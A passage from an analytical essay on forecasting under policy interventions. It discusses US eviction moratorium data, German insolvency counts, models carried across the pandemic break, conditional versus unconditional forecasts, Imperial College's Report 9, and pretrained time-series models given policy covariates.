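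Goldman Sachs made a more careful forecast than most. Its analysts thought that up to 750,000 households could face eviction by the end of the year (Morris, 2021, *750,000 households could face eviction in the next four months*). The forecast depended on rent relief remaining slow and no new moratorium being introduced (The Real Deal, 2021, *Goldman*).

Whether that forecast was too high depends on what "face eviction" means. Landlords normally file about 1.2 million eviction cases in four months. If filings nationwide ran at 50 to 65 percent of normal, as they did in the tracked places, landlords filed some 620,000 to 800,000 cases between September and December, so 750,000 would have been about right as a count of filings. But only about half of filings normally lead to an eviction order, so 750,000 was probably about twice the number of completed evictions.

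### Why filings rose slowly

Much of the intervention continued after the court ruling, which the forecasts of a surge had treated as its end. Eviction filings held steady or fell in eight of the 31 cities that Haas and colleagues tracked, and six of those eight had additional local protections. In New York City, which still had a state moratorium, filings in the three months after the ruling were just over 15 percent of average. In Houston they rose from 48 to 87 percent of average.

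Rental assistance was also reaching tenants faster, with state and local programmes paying out about $1.6 billion in June 2021 and $2.86 billion in October. Filings had rebounded almost at once during the brief gap in federal protection in 2020, before these programmes existed, which suggests that the money made a difference. However, filings also stayed below average in places that were slow to spend it. Cincinnati had paid out only about 15 percent of its first allocation, and its filings were at about 80 percent of average.

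Salim Furth, a housing researcher whom Reason interviewed, offers a different explanation. A landlord who can't find a replacement tenant gains little from an eviction, so filings might have fallen sharply in 2020 even without a ban. If so, the historical average overstates how many cases landlords would have filed without the moratorium, and the moratorium suppressed fewer than 1.55 million. Haas and colleagues also consider weak demand a possible cause, particularly in poorer neighbourhoods, but note that rents were rising in many cities, which is evidence against it.

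### Did the missing evictions come back?

In the places the Eviction Lab tracks, annual eviction filings stayed below their usual level through 2024, with no later surplus to make up for the cases missing from 2020 and 2021. Vallejo and colleagues' counts imply that filings were at about half their usual level in both of those years, a shortfall of more than 1.1 million cases, and at about 88 percent in 2022. Hepburn, Grubbs-Donovan and Hartley (2024), in *Preliminary Analysis*, report that filings in 2023 were 2.9 percent below the pre-pandemic average. Johnson, Stojanovic and Hepburn (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis*, report that they were about 4 percent below it in 2024.

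The Lab has since corrected the figures for several cities, including a significant undercount in Dallas from 2022 to 2024. Such corrections might turn a small annual deficit into a small surplus, but they are very unlikely to produce a surplus of a million cases. Some of the later filings were surely postponed cases, but there were too few extra cases overall to make up for the missing ones.

Filings differed widely between cities. New York City accounts for the whole shortfall in the 2024 total, and without it filings were more than 6 percent above average. Filings in Houston were 40.6 percent above average in 2022 and 43.8 percent above in 2023. In Las Vegas they were 56.8 percent above average in 2023, and landlords in Phoenix filed a record 86,946 cases in 2024.

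These increases lasted too long to be mainly a backlog, which should shrink as landlords work through it. Johnson and colleagues point to migration, growing demand for housing and weak tenant protections in the fast-growing cities of the South and West. The most recent figures also look more like a new level than a fading rebound. Hartley (2026), in *Preliminary Analysis*, counts 1.23 million filings across all tracked places in 2025, compared with 1.25 million in 2024. Houston's filings in 2025 were only 4 percent below their 2023–2024 average.

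*Extra-Judicial Evictions and Changing Landlord Strategies in Response to the Eviction Moratorium* (Goetz, Wang and Damiano, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about postponement, based on calls from the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area to HOME Line, a tenant hotline. Calls about formal evictions fell by 51 percent during Minnesota's moratorium and then tripled after it. The cumulative shortfall relative to the 2019 rate peaked at 1,694 calls, and later calls had made up all of it by the end of 2022.

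Goetz and colleagues also checked whether landlords shifted to informal evictions, such as changing the locks to force a tenant out without going to court. They found no significant change in calls about informal evictions during or after the ban, which is some evidence against the idea that low filing numbers hid a rise in evictions outside the courts. They conclude that some landlords ignored the moratorium while others waited for it to end.

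The court records do not show the same recovery. Star Tribune's *Minnesota eviction filings soared in 2022 and continue into new year* reports 18,855 filings statewide in 2022, 3,398 more than in 2019. But from mid-March through November 2020, filings in Minnesota were only 10 percent of their average. If 2019 was a typical year, those months had almost 9,900 fewer filings than usual. The 2022 increase made up for only about a third of that shortfall, without counting any from 2021.

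Calls fell by about half and filings fell by 90 percent, so calls needed a smaller increase to return to their baseline. Tenants also call when a landlord has only threatened eviction, so many calls have no corresponding court case. The baseline for calls covers only one year because in 2019 HOME Line began writing to every tenant with an eviction case, which greatly increased the number of calls.

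Even if later filings made up the entire shortfall from the ban, that would not prove that the postponed cases had returned. Landlords in Minneapolis and Saint Paul filed 11,178 cases in 2022, 13,431 in 2023 and 13,484 in 2024. The annual rate rose from 2.7 cases per 100 renter households before the pandemic to 4.7 in 2024. If filings stay that high, the excess over the pre-pandemic rate will eventually exceed any shortfall, even if every additional case is new. To distinguish postponed cases from new ones, researchers would have to follow the tenants who were in arrears during the ban and count how many were later taken to court.

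### Business insolvencies after 2020

Forecasters of business insolvencies also expected the rebound too early. Euler Hermes had forecast that insolvencies worldwide would rise 17 percent in 2020 and a further 16 percent in 2021. By the autumn of 2021, it expected them to fall 6 percent that year and rise 15 percent in 2022. With 2019 set at 100, the original forecast for 2021 was about 136 and the revised estimate was about 83. The overestimation ratio therefore grew from 1.33 for 2020 to about 1.64 for 2021.

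The German government fully restored companies' duty to file for insolvency in May 2021, but insolvencies kept falling that year and rose by only 4 percent in 2022. The table compares the Federal Statistical Office's counts with two baselines. One repeats the 2019 figure of about 18,700, and the other continues the earlier decline of 5 percent a year.

| Year | Insolvencies | Compared with 2019 | Compared with the declining trend |
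|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15,800 | −2,900 | −2,000 |
| 2021 | 14,000 | −4,800 | −2,900 |
| 2022 | 14,600 | −4,200 | −1,500 |
| 2023 | 17,800 | −900 | +2,500 |
| 2024 | 21,800 | +3,100 | +7,300 |

By the end of 2023, there had been about 12,800 fewer insolvencies than if the 2019 level had continued, and the surplus in 2024 made up only a quarter of that shortfall. If the baseline is instead the declining trend, the shortfall was about 6,400 by the end of 2022, and the surplus over the next two years was one and a half times as large. Whether the postponed insolvencies appear to have come back therefore depends on the baseline.

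Neither baseline allows for the energy crisis and the rise in interest rates that began in 2022, which would have pushed some healthy companies into insolvency. Insolvencies did later increase, but this is weak evidence for the earlier forecasts of a rebound, which assumed that companies would fail because support had ended.

### Models carried across the break

Two studies tested models built before the pandemic on data from after it began. Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Eviction Prediction*, tried to predict which rental properties in St. Louis would have an eviction filing in the next three months. They trained some models on data from January to October 2019 and others on the same months of 2021.

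They scored the models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen property with a filing than to one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One version used only past filings, and the other also used information about the neighbourhood and the owner.

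| Trained on | Tested on | Properties with a filing | AUC, past filings only | AUC, all information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nov 2019–Jan 2020 | 3.2% | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | Nov 2020–Jan 2021 | 1.9% | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 2019 | Nov 2021–Jan 2022 | 2.1% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 2021 | Nov 2021–Jan 2022 | 2.1% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 2021 | Nov 2022–Jan 2023 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The 2019 model that used all the information ranked properties as well during the federal moratorium as before it. In the winter after the ban ended, it did as well as the model trained on 2021 data. The version that used only past filings lost some accuracy, probably because the moratorium had changed which landlords filed, while the neighbourhoods and owners stayed much the same.

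However, AUC measures only the order of the scores. If the moratorium halved every property's risk, neither the order nor the AUC would change. If a model's scores correctly averaged 3.2 percent before the pandemic and that average stayed the same, the model would have predicted about 1.7 times as many properties with filings as there were in the winter of 2020–21. A charity could still have used the 2019 model to decide which buildings to visit first, but a court could not have relied on it to plan its workload.

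The second study, *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues, 2026), predicted how many patients would arrive during each shift at a large hospital in Mallorca. Arrivals dropped sharply in the pandemic and then recovered gradually. The researchers excluded data from March 2020 to December 2021, then tested their pre-pandemic models on 2022 data without retraining them.

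The next table shows the results for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the calendar, the resident population and tourist numbers. The percentage error is each error divided by the average of the forecast and the actual number.

| Shift | Error, March 2019–February 2020 | Error, 2022 | Average miss before | Average miss in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
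| Morning | 9.0% | 14.9% | 15 patients | 24 patients |
| Afternoon | 10.3% | 15.8% | 11 patients | 18 patients |
| Night | 12.1% | 15.3% | 9 patients | 11 patients |

Leaving out the abnormal months kept them from distorting the model, but its forecasts were still inaccurate afterwards. Crisafulli and colleagues attribute the larger errors to lasting changes in how people used the emergency department, and recommend retraining the model once there are enough new data.

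The model's age may explain part of the deterioration. Its training data ended in February 2018, about four to five years before the 2022 test and one to two years before the earlier test. Arrivals had been growing steadily, and a random forest can't predict values above the highest in its training data, so the model would probably have become less accurate by 2022 even without a pandemic.

The model also used no recent arrival figures, so it could not adjust to the change in level. The researchers' alternative, a seasonal time-series model, does use recent arrivals. They could not test it in the same way because it trains on the preceding year, and for the start of 2022 that year lay entirely within the pandemic.

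## Can a forecast allow for an intervention before it happens?

A forecaster who knows that a government might intervene can make a conditional forecast for each policy it could choose, including no intervention. Each one predicts what will happen if that policy is in force. An unconditional forecast predicts what will actually happen, so the forecaster must also judge how likely each policy is.

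In the invented court with the rising caseload, the analyst at month 60 expects 1,060 filings in month 72 without a moratorium and 530 with one. If the analyst sees a 20 percent chance that a moratorium will be in force that month, the mean forecast is:

0.8 × 1,060 + 0.2 × 530 = 954

### Assuming current policy

Official forecasters usually avoid estimating how likely their government is to take a particular action. The US Congressional Budget Office generally assumes in its baseline that current laws will stay in place, and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility bases its forecasts on the government's stated policies. This keeps the forecasters out of political arguments and gives legislators a fixed baseline for costing a proposal. Under the same convention, the court's analyst would publish a forecast of 1,060, however likely a moratorium seemed.

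The result is a conditional forecast, although readers often take it for a prediction. It can also depend on whether the forecaster assumes current law or current practice. The CDC's eviction order was due to expire on 31 December 2020. A forecaster assuming current law that autumn would have had the order end then, but extensions and a replacement order kept the ban in place almost continuously until late August 2021.

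### Why two scenarios say more than their average

The forecast of 954 has the smallest expected squared error, but it is a poor description of what the court should expect. If random variation has a standard deviation of 50 filings in either scenario, filings have only about a 10 percent chance of coming within 50 of 954, compared with about 55 percent for the forecast of 1,060.

A standard 95 percent interval around the mean would run from 527 to 1,381. It would exclude nearly half of the likely outcomes under a moratorium and include values above 1,300 that are implausible under either scenario.

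Suppose the court needs one clerk for every 106 filings. It needs ten clerks without a moratorium and five with one. If it plans for 954 filings, it hires nine, which is one too few in the more likely case and four too many in the other. A manager who sees both scenarios could hire five permanent clerks and five on short contracts.

Separate scenarios are also easier to update and check. If the chance of a moratorium rises to 60 percent, the mean falls to 742, but the two conditional forecasts stay the same. Afterwards, the analyst can compare the outcome with the forecast for the policy the government chose, though the other forecast remains untested. Checking the probabilities requires many such forecasts. If the probabilities are accurate, governments should adopt about ten of fifty policies that the analyst rated at 20 percent.

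Each scenario should include the circumstances in which the government would adopt the policy. If the government would impose a moratorium only in a recession that raised filings to 1,272, the forecast with a moratorium should be 636, not 530. The mean is then 975.

### Forecasts that change the policy

A forecast can prompt the policy that makes it wrong. Suppose a coming recession would raise eviction filings to 1,272, and the government will impose a moratorium if the published forecast exceeds 1,200. If the analyst publishes 1,272, the government imposes the moratorium and landlords file 636 cases. If the analyst anticipates the moratorium and publishes 636, the government does nothing and landlords file 1,272. No single number can be right in this example, because every forecast above 1,200 leads to 636 filings and every other forecast leads to 1,272.

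The problem is less severe when the government increases its response gradually as the forecast rises. If relief payments prevent one filing for every two forecast above 1,000, a forecast of about 1,181 comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist under fairly general conditions if people's reactions to it are continuous. But to find that forecast, the analyst must know how the government will react.

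Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving a pair of conditional forecasts, such as "1,272 without a moratorium and 636 with one", which remains valid whether or not the government imposes one. The eviction warning of August 2020 was conditional in this sense.

### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published what may be the best-known conditional forecasts of the pandemic. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated the spread of COVID-19 among people who met at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. In their main scenario, each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic, and 0.9 percent of infected people would die.

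| Scenario | Deaths in Great Britain | Can events test it? |
|---|---|---|
| No controls and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | No |
| Mitigation: isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | No |
| Suppression: distancing for everyone, with other measures, on and off for two years | 5,600 to 120,000 | Partly |

The figure of 20,000 deaths that critics and journalists often quote for suppression is only one of many entries in the report's tables, which cover different levels of infectiousness, different mixes of measures and different numbers of intensive care cases that trigger those measures.

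The first two forecasts describe policies that Britain did not follow, since the government imposed a lockdown a week later. The actual death toll therefore can't refute or confirm them, even though the estimate of about 230,000 UK deaths that Recht cites is close to the mitigation figure.

The 510,000 figure is also a poor counterfactual for judging the lockdown, because it rests on the assumption that nobody would have avoided infection by choice. Ferguson and colleagues thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without orders. Subtracting actual deaths from 510,000 therefore overstates how many lives government policy saved.

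Suppression is closest to what Britain attempted, but the official UK death count passed 120,000, the report's highest figure for suppression, in February 2021, less than a year into the two-year forecast period. The forecast was far too low as a guide to what would happen once the government took the advice. It is harder to judge as a conditional forecast, because the simulated government reimposed distancing whenever weekly intensive care cases passed a fixed threshold, and British governments followed no such rule. A more infectious variant also spread in late 2020.

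Ferguson and colleagues correctly warned that infections would rebound if governments relaxed the measures before a vaccine was available. Infections in Britain rose again in autumn 2020.

Recht (2026), in *Into the Waves*, makes a much harsher assessment. Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, regards the report as advocacy more than science and makes several objections:

- The simulation had over 900 parameters, most of them unknown, but the death tolls had no error bars.
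- The team did not release its model for more than a month.
- In a later sensitivity analysis by Edeling and colleagues, 20,000 deaths lay at the lower edge of a 68 percent interval, well below the average forecast.
- The team recommended suppression without estimating its effects on education or the economy.

Recht also rejects the defence that suppression would have worked if people had followed it properly, on the grounds that a measure is only effective if a real population will accept it. That is a fair standard for policy advice, but Ferguson and colleagues allowed for imperfect compliance. They assumed, for example, that only half of households would observe quarantine and that 70 percent would comply with case isolation.

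The criticism about uncertainty is only partly right. Ferguson and colleagues warned of "very large uncertainties" and wrote that long-term success was not at all certain. Their forecast of deaths without any action also ranged from 410,000 to 550,000 across the levels of infectiousness they tested. But their death tolls did not reflect the uncertainty in the fatality rate, which had a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 1.4 percent. If deaths are proportional to that rate, the forecast of 510,000 becomes a range of about 230,000 to 790,000.

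The best defence of the 510,000 figure is that it hardly depends on the simulation. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so if 81 percent caught the virus, as the model predicted, and 0.9 percent of those died, there would be about 475,000 deaths. The ranking of the policies also changed little when the researchers varied infectiousness and the fatality rate. A government choosing between policies needs the ranking more than the exact totals.

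Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later released *CovidSim Report 9*, a set of files for reproducing the results tables, which earned a certificate from CODECHECK, a code-checking initiative. This resolves doubts about whether the code produced the published numbers, but not about the assumptions. The UK government's page for the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, described it as the best assessment of the evidence at the time of writing.

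Recht's objection about costs is the most serious. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not considered economic or ethical implications, yet they concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Forecasts of deaths and hospital demand could support the claim that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, but they could not show that suppression was worth its cost.

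### What past values cannot reveal

Many forecasters now use pretrained models, which learn from a large collection of time series and then forecast new ones without further training. Training on more series does not give such a model information about what a legislature will decide next month.

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that no model that uses only a series' past values can allow for an intervention before it happens. They compare the problem to forecasting a circuit's output voltage without seeing the input. An engineer can make the output follow any path by choosing the right input, so the past output alone can't determine what comes next. The paper also cites a proposition that such a model's forecast error has a minimum above zero, which grows with the size and variability of the unseen intervention.

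The invented court gives a simple version of this minimum. If the analyst knows only that a moratorium has probability p and would prevent 530 filings, even the best forecast has an expected squared error, apart from ordinary noise, of:

p × (1 − p) × 530²

With p at 20 percent, this is 44,944, or a typical error of 212 filings. With p at 50 percent, the typical error is 265. If p is zero or one, the error disappears. The minimum therefore comes from uncertainty about the policy, and it would be lower if past filings helped predict the government's decision.

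Dai and colleagues also claim that a universal pretrained model for time series is a mistake in principle, because series from finance, medicine and engineering share no common rules. This broader claim does not follow from the point about interventions, and one of their main illustrations is flawed. They present the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as consistent with both a random upward drift and a machine settling towards a target of 10. But a machine that settles in the way they describe takes smaller and smaller steps, so after 1 and 2 it would continue with about 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4. They are still right that different processes can produce similar histories. For example, two courts may have identical records for sixty months and then differ completely because only one city bans evictions.

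### Models that accept outside information

The limit does not apply in the same way to a model that receives information about the policy. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretrained model from Amazon that accepts covariates, which are other series that may help predict the target. Some covariates are known only up to the forecast origin, while others, such as holidays or planned promotions, are also known for future dates. An analyst could include a moratorium by adding a column with 1 for each month the ban is due to be in force and 0 for every other month.

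Ansari and colleagues compared ten pretrained models, of which four could use covariates with known future values and five could use no covariates at all. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2 gained most from additional information on the 42 tasks that included covariates. In one of these tasks, promotion dates made its forecasts of shop sales much more accurate. Chronos-2 is the researchers' own model, but the results show that pretrained models need not rely on past values alone.

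The effect of a first moratorium is harder to forecast than the effect of a promotion. A shop's sales history contains many promotions, so the model can estimate their effect. Before a court's first moratorium, the policy column contains only zeros, so the model can't estimate from the court's own history how many filings the moratorium will prevent. It would need data from elsewhere, such as courts that have already had a moratorium.

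Models can also fail to use information that they accept as input. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three pretrained models a leading indicator, a second series that revealed the target's future values. On random walks, a perfect indicator reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a forecast that repeats the last value. They then compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a model with only 840 parameters, trained for each task. One task was to forecast the flow of the Delaware River using a gauge about 14 hours upstream. The other was an artificial test in which the indicator contained Nvidia's future share price.

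| Task and model | Error without indicator | Error with indicator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow, DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24% |
| River flow, Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 6% |
| Share price, DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | 62% |
| Share price, Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | 6% |

These results do not contradict those of Ansari and colleagues, because the indicator data stopped at the forecast origin. To use such data, a model must infer the delay between the indicator and the series being forecast. When a covariate is known for future dates, the model can use its value for the month it is forecasting. An announced moratorium is a covariate of this kind. A bill moving through a legislature, or a rise in rent arrears, is more like a leading indicator, which Chronos-2 used poorly.

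Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, found a related weakness in forecasts from past values alone. They generated series that switched between rising and falling at regular intervals, and gave the models 200 observations from which to forecast the next 200. Chronos-2 stopped reproducing the pattern when the switches were 50 or more steps apart, and Google's TimesFM-2.5 when they were 25 or more. Both models also tended to overstate how persistent a series was. Jander and colleagues could not tell whether the long intervals or the small number of visible switches caused the failure. Most policy changes are less predictable than these switches, so an analyst should not expect a model to forecast a moratorium by itself.

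### An experiment with policy dates

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a pretrained model forecasts better when given the date of a policy change. The paper uses infectious disease data from Thailand for 1980 to 2021, split into episodes of 30 time steps that each contain a known policy change. The model forecasts one episode at a time, using the other episodes, including those for other diseases, as examples.

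In the episode to be forecast, the policy change always came at step 12. In the examples, it came at a random point between steps 10 and 20, so the model could not learn a fixed date. One version received no date. The other two received each step's position relative to the change, either as a plain distance or as wave-shaped values. Dudley and colleagues did not retrain the model for any version. At every step, the model forecast the next three observations.

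The dates helped most just before the change, when the three-step forecast reached into the new period. The average error was then about 25 percent lower than without the dates. After the change, the advantage gradually disappeared as all versions received data from the new period.

All three versions were also given whether the policy was likely to raise or lower the number of cases, so the 25 percent measures only the gain from adding the date. A forecaster may be less sure of the direction in advance. The 25 percent is also the gain at the most favourable forecast origins, not the average gain. Dudley and colleagues do not report the number of episodes in their main text. The test included only episodes with a known policy change, so it did not measure the harm from announcing a date for a policy that is never introduced or has no effect.

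In their tests on artificial data, when a series switched to a new, unrelated process, the models without the date made errors almost ten times as large as those of an uninformed guess. The date let the other model stop relying on the old process but gave it no information about the new one, so it could do no better than that guess. In the Thai data, the other episodes could supply some of the missing information.

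In a second real-world test, the researchers gave the model the time to the nearest US Federal Reserve interest rate announcement when making daily forecasts of the Fed's main interest rate and the S&P 500 share index. Errors fell for both. But these announcements happen several times a year, so the model had many past examples to learn from.

### Borrowing from places that have adopted the policy

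Shen (2026), in *From Control to Treatment*, proposes a more explicit way to use evidence from elsewhere. Synthetic control looks back at a place that adopted a policy. Shen's method looks ahead at a place that has not, and forecasts what would happen there if it did. It has three steps:

1. Use the period before anyone had the policy to find a weighted mix of other places that tracked the target place.
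2. Use the later data from those places to learn how the outcome develops from month to month under the policy.
3. Apply the weights and the month-to-month rule to the latest data from those places.

Suppose courts A, B and C adopt a moratorium and the invented court does not. Their latest monthly filings are 700, 450 and 425, so the earlier mix of 50 percent court A, 30 percent court B and 20 percent court C gives 350 + 135 + 85 = 570 filings for the invented court had it adopted the same policy. If filings under the moratorium have been growing by 2 percent a month, the corresponding forecast for next month is about 581.

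The method assumes that the mix would still match the target under the policy and that the recent pattern will continue. A court with less generous rent relief than A, B and C might violate the first assumption, and the end of the moratorium would violate the second. The method also assumes no spillovers between places, and it doesn't work for the first place to adopt a policy, because there are no earlier adopters to learn from.

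Shen applied the method to American football stadiums in the 2020 season, when some cities admitted spectators and others did not. The method used only data available at the time of the decision to forecast how opening the closed stadiums would have affected COVID-19 cases. Opening did not appear to cause a systematic rise in local cases, which broadly agrees with an earlier study. That agreement is encouraging, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the closed stadiums had opened.

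### Stress tests for policy changes

Forecasters can at least test how a model would perform if a policy changed. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that average error on past data is a poor guide to this performance, because little of that data comes from disruptions. They propose applying an explicit, adjustable disruption to a real or simulated series and reporting the error at each level of severity.

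A tester could reduce the invented court's filings by 25, 50 or 75 percent, for three or sixteen months, with or without a rebound. The tester could also measure how much forecasts improve when the model is given the dates. The SynForecast experiment, which added a level shift at different points, was a simple test of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues propose testing models on invented disruptions because major failures are too rare to provide enough test cases. To the objection that invented disruptions are less realistic than historical ones, they reply that a good simulation can preserve the important features of real events. Because developers could tune their models to the published scenarios, they would hold back some combinations of settings for the final test. The paper reports no test results, so it is not yet known whether scores on these tests predict how well models do in a real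 policy change.

The choice of score also matters. Dai and colleagues recommend time-to-recovery, the number of periods after a break until a model's error first returns to its pre-break average. In the earlier example of the court with a flat caseload, the random walk recovers after one month and the seasonal naive forecast after twelve. The autoregression never recovers because it keeps overshooting by 100.

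When the data are noisy, however, a single month of low error can count as a recovery. If the autoregression's monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 50, its error falls below the old average in about one month in nine, even though the bias remains. It would have roughly a three-in-four chance of appearing to recover within a year. A tester could avoid this by averaging the error over several months. Models that were inaccurate before the break also recover more easily, because their error only has to return to a higher level, so the tester should report the earlier error alongside the recovery time.
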